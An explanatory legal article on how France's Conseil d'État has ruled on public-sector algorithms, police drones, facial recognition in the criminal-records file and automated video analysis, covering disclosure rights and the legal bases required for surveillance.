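# The Conseil d'État's case law on state algorithms and automated surveillance

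## The court, its procedures and the rules on disclosing public algorithms

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, hears disputes between people and public bodies. Separate courts under the Cour de cassation handle civil and criminal cases. Since 2020 litigants have asked the Conseil d'État whether police may film crowds from drones, whether towns may use software to analyse their camera images, and whether welfare funds may score claimants for risk. France has no single statute on state algorithms, so the court has relied on data-protection law, the law on access to administrative documents and its own case law on fundamental freedoms. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association founded in 2008, brought most of the cases.

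The Conseil d'État also advises the government. Ministers must send it every bill before the cabinet adopts it, and any decree on which a statute requires its opinion. Many police databases rest on such decrees. It may therefore advise on a surveillance decree and later judge it. Procedural rules bar members who took part in the advice from sitting in the case, and keep unpublished advisory papers from the judges who do sit. In a 2022 study for the prime minister, the Conseil d'État urged public bodies to use AI more and proposed that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, supervise it.

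### Three ways to bring a case

The fastest procedure is the urgent liberty application (référé-liberté). A person whose fundamental freedom is at stake, or an association that defends that freedom, may bring one. The application can target a practice even if there is no formal decision. The claimant must show a serious and manifestly illegal breach of a fundamental freedom, and that a remedy is needed almost immediately. A single judge normally rules, in principle within 48 hours, and may order any measure needed to protect the freedom, including a halt to the practice. The losing side can appeal to the Conseil d'État within 15 days. La Quadrature du Net used this procedure against the Paris police drones in 2020. The requirement that the breach be manifestly illegal is a drawback for claimants, because a judge with two days to rule will rarely decide a finely balanced point of law against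 the State.

A suspension application (référé-suspension) has a less demanding legal test but requires more paperwork. The claimant must already have filed an annulment action against the same decision, and must show urgency and a serious doubt about the decision's legality. Urgency means serious and immediate harm to the claimant, to a public interest or to the interests an association defends. Judges sometimes presume urgency. In June 2019, the Conseil d'État held that placing a prisoner in solitary confinement creates urgency in principle. The law sets no deadline for a ruling, which usually takes a few weeks. A suspension freezes the decision until the court rules on the annulment action.

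That annulment action (recours pour excès de pouvoir) is the ordinary route. Anyone with a sufficient interest may bring it, generally within two months of the act's publication or notification, without having to show urgency. The court fully reviews the act's legality, which often takes a year or more. Challenges to decrees and ministerial regulations go straight to the Conseil d'État. A challenge to a mayor's decision starts in a local administrative tribunal and may reach the Conseil d'État only at the last stage, on points of law. Annulment normally voids the act retroactively, though the court can postpone the effect. The court can also issue orders to the authority, backed by penalties. In July 2020 the Conseil d'État (2020) set a penalty of €10 million per half-year against the State, which had only partly carried out a 2017 ruling on air pollution.

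An authority cannot escape the last two procedures by failing to reply. If someone asks a minister to repeal a decree and hears nothing for two months, the silence counts as a refusal, which the claimant can challenge. Because authorities must repeal unlawful regulations on request, associations can challenge an old decree this way long after the original two-month time limit has passed. For requests for documents, one month's silence counts as a refusal, and the applicant must then seek a non-binding opinion from the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, before suing. When the student union UNEF asked the University of La Réunion for its admissions algorithms, the university's silence became a refusal on 22 November 2018 (Conseil d'État, 2020).

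### Data protection and the need for a legal basis

France's data-protection law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL and originally gave everyone a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing whose results an authority used against them. Parliament has since rewritten it to fit two EU texts. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers most public services, including welfare funds. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law authorises with safeguards. The Police Directive (EU 2016/680) covers authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute offences. It allows them to process sensitive data, including biometric identifiers, only where strictly necessary. Defence and state security fall outside both texts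 and have their own rules in the 1978 law.

The legal basis a system needs depends on what it does. Under the GDPR, a public body may rely on its public task if that task has a basis in law. For the State's policing and public-security systems, the 1978 law requires a ministerial order issued after the CNIL has given a reasoned opinion, or a decree reviewed by the Conseil d'État if the system processes sensitive data. Under Article 34 of the Constitution, only Parliament can set the rules on the fundamental guarantees of civil liberties, so some forms of surveillance require a statute. Much of the later litigation concerns how specific the authorising text must be.

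The CNIL's opinions on draft texts do not bind the government. It can inspect systems, issue formal notices and order changes, but it cannot fine the State. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Dossier documentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) reproduces the CNIL's 2017 notice on the university admissions platform then in use. For non-selective courses, an algorithm ranked applicants by home district, order of preference and family situation, broke ties with a random number and sent out offers automatically. Nobody reviewed the result, even when an applicant complained. The CNIL found that this was an unlawful decision based solely on automated processing. It also found a breach of the right of access, because applicants learned nothing about how the algorithm worked. In December 2017, the Conseil d'État annulled the circular behind the random draw. The statute allowed a draw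 only exceptionally, but in many oversubscribed courses it was separating hundreds of tied candidates at a time.

Much of this law is European, so the Conseil d'État sometimes has to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret it, through a procedure called a preliminary reference. The Conseil d'État suspends its case, typically for more than a year, and then applies the Court of Justice's answer to the facts. As a court of last resort, it must refer any question of EU law that matters to the outcome unless the answer is already clear. The parties may ask for a reference but cannot compel one. Doubts about whether a French statute respects the Constitution go instead to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), a separate body that must rule within three months.

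### What a citizen may learn

The 2016 law for a Digital Republic created most of the disclosure rules. Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration applies to individual decisions taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm. If the person asks, it must also provide the rules of the processing and the main features of how it applied them. Under an implementing decree, this includes how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and from where, the parameters and their weights as applied to that person, and the operations it performed. Article L. 312-1-3 requires all but small administrations to publish the rules of their main decision-making algorithms online. Under Article L. 300-2, source code counts as an administrative document that anyone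 may request. All these duties are subject to exceptions for protected secrets, such as those concerning defence, public security and the detection of offences, and the CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, has refused to release code for its risk score.

The duty to state that an algorithm was used began as a Senate amendment, which the government opposed (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*). The senators reasoned that a right to ask about an algorithm would stay "virtual" if people did not know one had been used. Two years later, with administrations slow to comply, the Senate's law committee proposed voiding any decision that lacked the notice. The government accepted the sanction but moved it to Article 47 of the 1978 law, which covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

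That nullity rule took effect on 1 July 2020. In December, in *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, the member of parliament Forteza (2020) asked the health and solidarity minister why the family-benefit funds still seemed to display no notice, notably on claims for the *prime d'activité*, an in-work benefit. Forteza also asked whether the rule now put the funds' decisions at risk. The question lapsed unanswered when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022.

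The Constitutional Council had attached further conditions in June 2018, when it upheld the provision allowing fully automated administrative decisions. An authority must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council therefore held that no administration may base a decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's oversight and validation. An administration also may not base a decision exclusively on an algorithm if protected secrets prevent disclosure of how it works, or if the processing involves sensitive data. Under these conditions, administrations can still use machine learning if officials validate each version before use. The limits do not apply to systems that only assist a human decision-maker, which is how administrations usually describe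 theirs.

### The Parcoursup ruling

Parcoursup, the national platform for university applications, replaced the earlier admissions system in 2018. A commission for each course examines applications, and some commissions use a software tool to pre-rank them. The student union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for the tool's algorithms and their source code. The university did not answer, which the Tribunal administratif de Guadeloupe (2019) treated as a refusal dated 18 August 2018. The union sued, and the tribunal ordered disclosure on 4 February 2019.

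On 12 June 2019 the Conseil d'État overturned that judgment. It accepted that the general disclosure rules apply in principle to the algorithms, including source code, that universities use for individual decisions. But the 2018 statute that set up Parcoursup contained a special clause to protect the secrecy of the commissions' deliberations. Under this clause, the general duties are met once candidates know that they may request the criteria and methods applied to their application, and the teaching-related reasons for the decision. Reading the clause with the parliamentary debates, the court concluded that Parliament had given access only to candidates, and only to information on how the university had examined their own application. The student union was a third party, so it had no right of access. AEF info's *Une université peut ne pas communiquer à un tiers les règles* (2019) noted that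 the court also reminded institutions that they have had to publish their general selection criteria since March 2019.

The ruling is narrow because it depends on an exception that Parliament wrote for one platform. The CADA had interpreted the exception the same way in January 2019, although it openly deplored the clause. It added that universities could still publish voluntarily, and that the information given to candidates should be complete enough to include, where relevant, elements of the algorithm.

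UNEF then challenged the clause itself in its case against the University of La Réunion, and the Conseil d'État referred the constitutional question in January 2020. La Quadrature du Net intervened in UNEF's support. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) derived a right of access to administrative documents from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of Rights, under which society may hold public officials to account. It held that Parliament could limit that right to protect the commissions' independence, particularly since no commission may decide on the algorithm's output alone and refused candidates can learn how the criteria were weighted. But Parliament could not permanently deny access to everyone else. Once each admissions round ends, institutions must publish the criteria they used and the extent to which they relied on algorithms.

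Publishing the extent to which an algorithm is used discloses much less than publishing the algorithm itself. The LIJ (2020), the legal newsletter of the education ministries, summarised the Conseil d'État's final ruling of 15 July 2020 approvingly; the higher-education ministry had defended the clause. The universities had by then handed over reports on their criteria, so the court found nothing left to decide on that point, and it rejected the demand for algorithms and source code. In February 2020 the national audit office had found that the commissions were increasingly automating their work and that the expectations they published did not always match the settings they used. It recommended repealing the clause. Readers of an institution's own report would learn of such a mismatch only if the institution chose to mention it.

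### How the right of access fares in court

The general rules apply in full outside Parcoursup. In 2023 Ducros and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists at the university of Paris-Est Créteil, tested how these rules work in practice by filing requests about fourteen public and private algorithms, ranging from a metro turnstile to the scoring of tax-fraud risk. They received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. Only the public employment agency, then called Pôle emploi, disclosed anything, providing the source code of a tool that prioritised jobseekers' emails.

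The team then searched the courts' open database for rulings that cited Article L. 311-3-1 between June 2022 and August 2024. It found 163, about six a month, of which 161 concerned social benefits, mostly demands that claimants repay money. The argument that the algorithm notice was missing succeeded once, on 6 December 2022, when the tribunal of Cergy-Pontoise held that the missing notice was a formal defect that made a demand for repayment of housing benefit unlawful. Claimants won on other grounds in about two-fifths of the cases, so the courts were not simply siding with the benefit funds.

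Ducros and colleagues found that the tribunals nearly always treated the selection of a claimant for a check as separate from the repayment decision. An algorithm may have made the selection, but a sworn inspector then examined the file and a human decided that money was owed. On this reasoning, the repayment decision is not based on the algorithm, so there is no duty to mention it. Eight judgments required the algorithm to be the *sole* basis of the decision, a condition that appears in the 1978 law but not in Article L. 311-3-1. Five others, one of them from the Conseil d'État, held that a partial basis is enough. Five faulted claimants for failing to prove that an algorithm had been involved, which is hard to do when the authority has not disclosed it. Thirty-seven described the notice as merely an aid to requesting documents, whose absence does not affect the decision's validity.

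The Conseil d'État's general case law on benefits is a further obstacle. In rulings of 3 June 2019, summarised in its digest for that month, it told judges hearing disputes over benefit entitlement to decide what the person is owed and to disregard defects in the decision. A claimant who wants a benefit restored therefore cannot rely on a missing notice, and the Cergy-Pontoise tribunal rejected the argument for this reason in July 2022. The instruction does not cover disputes over money already paid.

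The figures are uncertain because the database is incomplete and its search engine sometimes omits rulings. More important, a single lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, who had trained in internet law before moving into benefits work, represented the claimant in 90 percent of the cases. The study therefore shows how one argument fared in one field. It provides little evidence of how courts would treat a well-prepared request for an algorithm's rules, because hardly anyone made one. The team found only two relevant judgments on source code in the whole period. Claimants who lost also almost never took their cases to the Conseil d'État, which the team attributes to discouragement and the difficulty of getting legal aid there.

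European law may yet weaken the distinction between selection and decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, on a preliminary reference from a German court, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender relies heavily on it. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, has suggested applying that reasoning to benefit checks. Ducros and colleagues are more cautious. The Court of Justice treated the score as a separate decision from the bank's refusal of credit, so a French claimant might do better to challenge the targeting directly than to challenge the repayment demand that follows it.

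## Police drones over Paris and the decree that followed

On 18 March 2020, the day after France's first Covid-19 lockdown began, the Paris police started filming the streets from a drone to enforce it. The prefecture of police, the State's police authority in the capital, had fifteen drones and used one a day for this. No decree or ministerial order covered the flights. The press revealed them on 25 April. A week later La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme (LDH), a human-rights association, filed an urgent liberty application with the Paris administrative court.

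The associations argued that drones could watch much larger areas than fixed cameras and follow people as they moved, yet were not subject to comparable rules. No text limited how long the police could keep the images or who could see them, and nobody told people that a drone was filming them. The prefect replied that officers filmed with a wide-angle lens, so nobody could be identified from the images, and that the drone sent back only two or three hours of footage a day.

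The Tribunal administratif de Paris, in its *Ordonnance du 5 mai 2020* (2020), rejected the application without a hearing, as an emergency Covid rule allowed. It accepted the prefect's account because nothing in the file contradicted it. But it also quoted the prefecture's statement to a newspaper that the images did not identify individuals except in criminal investigations, and that officers wiped the memory card after each mission. The court therefore knew that the drones could identify people, but it set this aside because nobody had shown that the police had used them that way since the lockdown began. On this view, the police were not handling personal data and so needed no authorising text.

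### What the equipment could do

The associations appealed to the Conseil d'État, which heard them on 15 May. The lockdown had ended four days earlier, and the interior minister argued that the case was now moot. But the police were still flying drones, now to spot gatherings that broke the reopening rules.

The day before the hearing, the prefecture described its drone use in a note, which the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020) summarises. Pilots flew the drones at 80 to 100 metres, with a wide-angle lens and without using the zoom. The drones no longer carried a memory card, so they recorded nothing. They relayed live images to a command centre, where an operator could send a unit to disperse a gathering or broadcast a message through the drone's loudspeaker. The police said they wanted a general picture of how crowded the city was and were not trying to identify offenders.

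The judge accepted nearly all of this, finding that the aim was legitimate and that flights following the note would not in themselves seriously and manifestly breach a fundamental freedom. But the note only described how the police were then choosing to fly. The drones had a threefold optical zoom and could fly lower than 80 metres, and nothing in their design prevented officers from using them to identify people. The Police Directive defines personal data as information about an identified or *identifiable* person. Since the drones could capture identifying images if officers used them differently, the judge held that the images were personal data.

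The first court expected the associations to prove that the police had identified someone, which people on the ground could hardly do without access to the footage. The Conseil d'État instead looked for a safeguard against identification and found only an internal note written the day before the hearing. Its reasoning only requires the State to adopt rules before it films, which limits the force of the objection that almost any camera with a zoom would then produce personal data, even if nobody uses the zoom.

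The flights counted as data processing even though the drones had no memory card, because the directive's definition includes collecting, transmitting and consulting data. They therefore needed the ministerial order or decree that the 1978 law requires for State policing systems, and there was none. Given the risk of misuse, the judge held that operating the drones without a text setting binding conditions of use and safeguards was itself a serious and manifestly illegal breach of the right to privacy. The case was simple enough for an urgent procedure because the judge only had to find that a compulsory text was missing, without weighing the value of the flights against their intrusiveness.

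The order required the State to stop the flights immediately. The State could resume them if it adopted a regulation after consulting the CNIL, or if it fitted the drones with devices that made it impossible to identify the people filmed, however officers used the drones. The order applied only to the enforcement of health rules in Paris. LDH (2020) suggested that the ruling had probably prompted the CNIL to disclose that it had been investigating police drones since 23 April.

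### Blurred images of demonstrations

The prefecture first tried a technical solution, and in June 2020 it began testing software that blurred silhouettes, vehicles, windows and glass doors in the live video. On 17 July the prefect told the public-order directorate that he had asked the interior ministry for a regulation. Until it came, officers were to use this kind of software whenever they relayed images to the command centre, and they continued to fly drones over demonstrations.

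La Quadrature du Net filed a suspension application on 25 October. No published decision authorised the flights, so the association first had to prove that the police had decided to use drones. It produced photographs from Twitter, a newspaper report of gendarmerie drones at protests on 17 September, and its own observations of police launching drones at a march for undocumented migrants on 17 October. It also cited the ministry's new national plan for policing protests, which called for more drones and described aerial cameras as useful for identifying troublemakers. The minister did not deny the flights. In its *Ordonnance du 4 novembre 2020* (2020), the Tribunal administratif de Paris inferred an unwritten decision to keep using drones but refused to suspend it, because only blurred video reached the command centre and the association had not shown that the blurring failed to prevent identification.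 The police maintained that the blurring worked even if a drone zoomed in or flew close to the ground.

The Conseil d'État overturned this on 22 December, with two chambers sitting together instead of a single judge. Its *Decision n° 446155* (2020) describes how the system handles the images. The drone films the crowd and sends the video to a server. The server splits it into frames, searches them for personal data, blurs what it finds, reassembles the video and passes it on. Blurring is thus one step in processing that starts when the drone collects clear images. Since those images may identify people, the police were processing personal data from the outset, regardless of what officers in the command centre saw.

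The court was deciding whether the surveillance needed a legal text. Blurring does reduce the intrusion if nobody ever views the original, so the police had a reasonable point, but it was about whether the surveillance was proportionate. The ruling also leaves very little room for the second option in the May order, because a technical device would have to stop the drone from capturing identifiable images in the first place, and such a drone would be of limited use to the police.

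The Conseil d'État then decided the suspension application itself. It found urgency because the drones could film large numbers of people and affect the freedom to demonstrate, and the minister had offered no evidence that the police needed them to secure demonstrations. The lack of a text authorising the drones created a serious doubt about legality. The court ordered the prefect to stop using drones to monitor gatherings in public streets until such a text was issued. This time it did not mention a technical alternative.

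The ruling bound only the Paris police. Three weeks later the CNIL sanctioned the interior ministry in its *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021). Desai reported for the Anadolu news agency that this sanction covered the whole country and all the ministry's services, including their use of drones in criminal investigations. MediaLaws' *CNIL sanctions Ministry of Interior for unlawful use of drones* shows that the CNIL objected to more than the lack of an authorising text. The ministry had also failed to tell the regulator that its own impact assessment had found a high risk to people's rights. The CNIL also found that the ministry blurred images only after collecting them, and that the blurring did not guarantee anonymity.

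### Parliament's two attempts

The government now needed a legal basis for police drones. The prime minister had already asked the Conseil d'État, in its advisory role, about airborne cameras. It responded with its *Avis relatif à l'usage de dispositifs aéroportés de captation d'images* (2020) in September, three months before the judges ruled on the demonstrations. In April 2021 the interior ministry, replying to a written question from Pires Beaune (2020), a Socialist member of parliament, pointed to the drone provisions of a "global security" bill then before Parliament. A decree would set out the details.

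Opposition members of both houses referred the bill to the Constitutional Council. They argued that it allowed drones for too many purposes, did not require the flights to be necessary, and set no limits on their duration or area. On 20 May 2021 the Council struck out the provisions on police drones (Conseil constitutionnel, 2021). It accepted that Parliament could authorise police drones for criminal investigations and to keep order. But it required special safeguards, because a drone can film very large numbers of people anywhere, unnoticed, and follow their movements.

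The Conseil constitutionnel found four weaknesses in the bill. Investigators could use drones for any offence, however minor, and municipal police could use them to enforce any order a mayor issued. The bill set no limit on the area under surveillance, and no maximum duration except for municipal police. Except at demonstrations and when investigating less serious offences, officers did not have to show that other ways of filming would be difficult or dangerous. The bill also did not cap the number of drones in the air. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-834 DC du 20 janvier 2022* (2022), the Council objected to the combined effect of these features, none of which was unconstitutional alone.

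The government tried again within months, in a bill on criminal liability and internal security. La Quadrature du Net (2021) urged the Council to strike this text down too. It argued that the new text still lacked most of the safeguards missing from the old one and in some respects offered fewer, but conceded that the provisions on criminal investigations and municipal police were somewhat more precise. The government told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that it had taken account of the Council's decision and of the Conseil d'État's opinion on the bill.

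The Constitutional Council upheld most of the drone provisions on 20 January 2022, but added three binding interpretations. A prefect, the State's representative in each department, may authorise drones only after checking that less intrusive means are unavailable or would seriously endanger officers. A prefect may renew an authorisation only if drones are still the only way to achieve its purpose. The police may not later run facial recognition on the images with software outside the drone. The Council struck out a clause that let police fly drones for up to four hours in an emergency after only informing the prefect, and it again rejected the scheme for municipal police drones. The statute became the law of 24 January 2022.

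### The decree of April 2023

The implementing decree came on 19 April 2023, nearly fifteen months later. The prefect of the Tarn, in southern France, signed an authorisation the next day, as La Quadrature du Net (2023) pointed out to the court. ADELICO, an association that defends constitutional freedoms, and a private individual asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the decree. La Quadrature du Net, LDH, a judges' union, a lawyers' union and the trade union Solidaires intervened in support.

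The claimants argued that the long delay showed that the police could manage without drones. Their main legal complaint was that the decree largely repeated the statute, contained no criteria for choosing between live viewing and recording, and left such matters to "doctrines of use", internal guidelines that the ministries had not published. La Quadrature du Net added that footage of a protest can reveal sensitive data, such as political opinions, which the police may process only where absolutely necessary. The minister replied that they had shown no serious and immediate harm, that public order weighed against suspension, and that none of the arguments cast serious doubt on the decree.

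The judge refused to suspend it. The Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 24 mai 2023* (2023) relies on the following safeguards, drawn from the statute, the decree and the Constitutional Council's interpretations:

- The police may use drones for six purposes only: to protect particularly exposed places and public buildings, to secure gatherings liable to cause serious disorder, to prevent terrorism, to regulate traffic for reasons of public order, to monitor borders and to rescue people. Customs officers may use them against smuggling.
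- The prefect must authorise the use in a written, reasoned decision, after checking that it is necessary and proportionate and that less intrusive means will not do.
- The authorisation must specify the purpose, the area and the maximum number of cameras. It lasts three months at most or, for a gathering, only as long as the gathering.
- Drones may not film continuously, record sound or use facial recognition, and the police may not link the images automatically to other files.
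- Officers may not aim to film the inside of homes or their entrances. If a home comes into view, they must stop recording, or delete the images within 48 hours if they could not stop.
- The police must delete recordings within seven days of each mission, apart from those they use in legal or disciplinary proceedings or anonymise for training. In the meantime nobody may view them except to report an offence to the judicial authorities.
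- Officers may not use sensitive data alone to pick out a category of people, and a log must record who consults the images and why.
- The police must inform the public by appropriate means, subject to exceptions.

According to the Conseil d'État's order, police at a demonstration may not withhold public notice on the ground that it would defeat their purpose, but they may still do so if urgency or operating conditions prevent it. The court's press release, *Emploi de drones à des fins de maintien de l'ordre* (2023), goes further than the order and states that the decree excludes any exception at gatherings.

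On the complaint of vagueness, the Conseil d'État reasoned that a general decree need not settle questions that a prefect must answer in each case. Surveillance is lawful if all the safeguards are respected, and anyone who doubts that they have been can challenge the authorisation, urgently if necessary. The ministries could leave operational detail to their guidelines, which they did not have to publish but which the CNIL could inspect. The Conseil d'État did tighten one rule, holding that officers may continue recording a home only when material circumstances, such as the speed of the flight, make it impossible to stop, and never because the footage might be useful.

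This approach moved the dispute from one national text to a series of local decisions, which associations must find and challenge before the flights end. *Drones policiers légalisés*, a thread on the activist forum Technopolice, asked readers to document flights, request official papers and bring local cases. Some claimants were already challenging an authorisation of 16 May 2023 at the Tribunal administratif de Toulouse (2023). They argued that it covered too large an area for too long, and the prefect replied that they had no standing to sue. On 13 July the administrative court in Pau suspended an authorisation that the prefect of the Pyrénées-Atlantiques had signed seventeen days earlier, and the minister appealed to the Conseil d'État (2023).

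### The ruling on the merits

The May 2023 order was provisional, and the annulment actions against the decree continued until the Conseil d'État's *Décision du 30 décembre 2024* (2024) rejected all four. La Quadrature du Net and ADELICO had also asked the court to refer questions on the Police Directive to the Court of Justice. Dataring, another association, had argued that the police could not truly anonymise the footage they kept for training.

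The court's treatment of the purposes decided the case. Because the decree repeated purposes that Parliament had set in the statute, the claimants could challenge them through the decree only by arguing that the statute itself conflicted with France's international commitments. The court found that none had done so. It answered the objection about sensitive data by pointing to the prefect's duty to look for less intrusive means before each authorisation, and added that nobody could seriously claim that drones would never be absolutely necessary for any of the listed purposes. This did not fully answer La Quadrature du Net's complaint that the purposes were so broad that they would also allow unnecessary flights. The court left that risk to prefects and to the judges who review their decisions.

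The Conseil d'État rejected the other objections too. The ministry had sent the CNIL a general impact assessment before the CNIL gave its opinion, and individual services could supplement it later. Reporting an offence that a drone happened to film did not turn crowd surveillance into a criminal investigation. Nothing in the file showed that anonymising the training footage was technically impossible. The Conseil d'État declined to refer any question to the Court of Justice, saying only that its reasoning made this unnecessary.

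The 2024 ruling seems weaker than the 2023 order on when prefects must publish authorisations. In 2023 the judge held that they must publish them early enough for people to go to court, except where a grave situation made the flight imperatively urgent. In 2024 the court required such early publication "as far as possible". The time for a challenge can be very short. When claimants went to the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2025) over a surveillance order for the protests of 10 September 2025, the prefect filed his defence the day before the protests. He argued that the surveillance was urgent because nobody yet knew where the crowds would gather.

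## Facial recognition, automated video analysis and the identification of internet users

La Quadrature du Net won the 2020 drone cases because no legal text authorised the flights. It could not use that argument against facial recognition, because the government had issued decrees for both of the systems the association challenged. La Quadrature du Net therefore had to show that the decrees broke the conditions EU law sets for biometric data, and it lost both cases.

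### Consent and the ALICEM app

A decree of 13 May 2019 authorised ALICEM, a phone app through which the government planned to give people a verified digital identity for online services. To open an account, users had to let the app compare their face with their passport photograph. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and the government relied on the exception for explicit consent.

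La Quadrature du Net, in its *Requête introductive d'instance* (2019), asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree. It mainly argued that consent is free only if people can refuse, whereas anyone who wanted an ALICEM account had to accept facial recognition. It also asked the court to refer two questions to the Court of Justice: how closely an alternative must match the biometric service for consent to count as free, and whether the app collected more data than it needed.

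On 4 November 2020 the Conseil d'État dismissed the case without referring either question. According to a translated passage in *Facial Recognition and Social Distrust*, published by CVPIP, a French research chair on personal data, nothing in the file showed that other equally secure means of verifying identities entirely online existed when the government issued the decree. The court therefore accepted that the app's purpose required biometric data. On consent, it looked at access to the online services instead of the account. *The French Conseil d'Etat Released a new Decision on Facial Recognition*, a summary on the website AI-Regulation, explains that the court considered people free to refuse because they could also reach those services by non-biometric means.

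The court thus held that ordinary logins were too weak to replace facial recognition but good enough to make consent free. This is defensible because necessity depends on the government's aim, while free consent depends on what a person loses by refusing. But the reasoning on consent depends on the services available at the time. If a service accepted only ALICEM, anyone who refused facial recognition would lose access to it, and that reasoning would no longer hold.

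### Strict necessity and the criminal-records file

The police do not rely on consent when they search for a suspect. The French police and gendarmerie share a criminal-records file, the TAJ (*traitement des antécédents judiciaires*), on people involved in their investigations, including some whom courts later acquitted. In February 2022 it held more than 24 million personal files, according to *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* (FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, 2026). FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh is La Quadrature du Net's lawyer and argued this case for the association, and Le Querrec is its legal officer.

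Article R. 40-26 of the code of criminal procedure allows the file to contain photographs suitable for facial recognition. Officers can submit an image of an unknown person, such as a still from a street camera, and software searches the file for matching faces. The police ran 375,000 such searches in 2019, according to La Quadrature du Net's *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition* (2022).

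The French version of the Police Directive uses "absolute necessity" for its strict-necessity condition on biometric data. La Quadrature du Net (2020) argued that the provision on photographs failed this test. On 26 April 2022, the Conseil d'État held that storing the photographs satisfied the condition. The court reasoned that identifying someone from an image could be absolutely necessary to find offenders and prevent breaches of public order. It also found that the file covered several million suspects, so officers could not compare faces by hand, let alone as reliably as a properly configured algorithm.

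This reasoning starts from the existing size of the file. Only software can search millions of photographs, but that does not show that the police needed to store them all in searchable form. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec object that the State could justify almost any biometric system this way by collecting more data. They also accuse the court of confusing necessity with usefulness.

They cite an April 2021 ruling on GendNotes, a note-taking app for gendarmes with a free-text field that could hold sensitive data. La Quadrature du Net had argued that paper notebooks were already sufficient. Alexandre Lallet, the *rapporteur public*, who gives the judges an independent opinion on each case, replied that by this logic no automated processing would ever be necessary. Lallet was right that a test any paper substitute could defeat would be absurd, but the court could have rejected that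 extreme version and still asked how much sensitive data the gendarmes needed to record.

The Court of Justice set out a stricter test in a Bulgarian case in January 2023. Processing sensitive data is strictly necessary only if less intrusive means could not reasonably achieve the aim as effectively. National courts must also consider how important the aim is and check with particular care that the authority collects no more data than it needs. The French ruling partly satisfies this test, because comparison by eye would be less effective, but it is weaker on the amount of data collected.

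In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on how photographs enter the French file. The case concerned a protester detained in Paris in May 2020 and charged with refusing to give fingerprints and a photograph. The Court held that the Police Directive does not allow police to collect such data systematically from everyone they reasonably suspect of an offence. The law must define the purposes of collection precisely, and officers must decide in each case whether it is strictly necessary and give reasons. If they give no reasons, the person cannot be punished for refusing, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, explains in *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data* (2026).

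The French government had argued that officers already had discretion over whether to collect the data, and that giving reasons would overburden them. La Quadrature du Net's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* reports that neither argument succeeded, and that lawyers describe collection in police stations as routine. It also reports that the file holds 9 million photographs. The judgment did not concern facial-recognition searches, so the 2022 ruling stands. But if the police collected many of those photographs without assessing the need for each, the State can hardly cite their number as proof that facial recognition is necessary.

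The Conseil d'État had also assumed that authorised officers would run the searches for the purposes set out in the code. In March 2026 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police were photographing people in the street with work phones and matching their faces against the file. French law allows only specially authorised officers to run such searches, and only during an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. The CNIL had already reprimanded the interior and justice ministries in October 2024 for failing to correct inaccurate records and to inform the people in the file. It gave the ministries until 31 October 2026 to comply.

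### Nice and the cars outside schools

Nice wanted to use software to detect illegally parked vehicles outside its schools. The software analysed images from the city's street cameras continuously during school hours and alerted the municipal police in real time. It did not identify faces. The city said that this would prevent disturbances and keep the schools safe.

The CNIL inspected Nice's systems in April 2023. In November 2024 it ordered the city to carry out an impact assessment and submit its plans to the CNIL for an opinion. In its opinion of 15 May 2025, the CNIL concluded that current law did not permit the system for schools. Nice asked the Conseil d'État to annul this part of the opinion, and the CNIL defended the need for a legal basis.

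The city relied on Article L. 251-2 of the internal security code, which allows public authorities to install cameras on public roads for certain purposes. The city's aims were among these purposes, which include protecting public buildings, detecting traffic offences and preventing terrorism. On 30 January 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026) held that permission to install cameras does not extend to algorithms that systematically and automatically analyse the images, unless a provision expressly allows it. It found no other provision that authorised such algorithms and dismissed the city's case.

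The court dealt with this in one paragraph and did not explain why software needs permission that a human operator does not. Nice could fairly say that an officer watching the same camera might lawfully notice the same car, but an officer can watch only a few screens at a time, while software can examine every image from every connected camera. In a 2022 position paper, the CNIL had warned that analysing images of public places, where people also protest and worship, can create a feeling of widespread surveillance.

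Parliament's own conduct supports the court's reading. Article 10 of the 2023 law on the Paris Olympics authorised a trial of automated video analysis at sports, recreational and cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious attacks. That provision would have served little purpose if the ordinary rules on cameras already allowed such analysis. The implementing decree lists eight things that the software may detect:

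- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowding
- fire

Software that detects a vehicle in a prohibited area can be lawful near a stadium during a major event, but similar software is unlawful outside a school on an ordinary morning.

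Nice also argued that its system was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Conseil d'État did not rule on this point because it would have made no difference. The Act imposes extra duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, but operators of other systems still need a legal basis for processing personal data.

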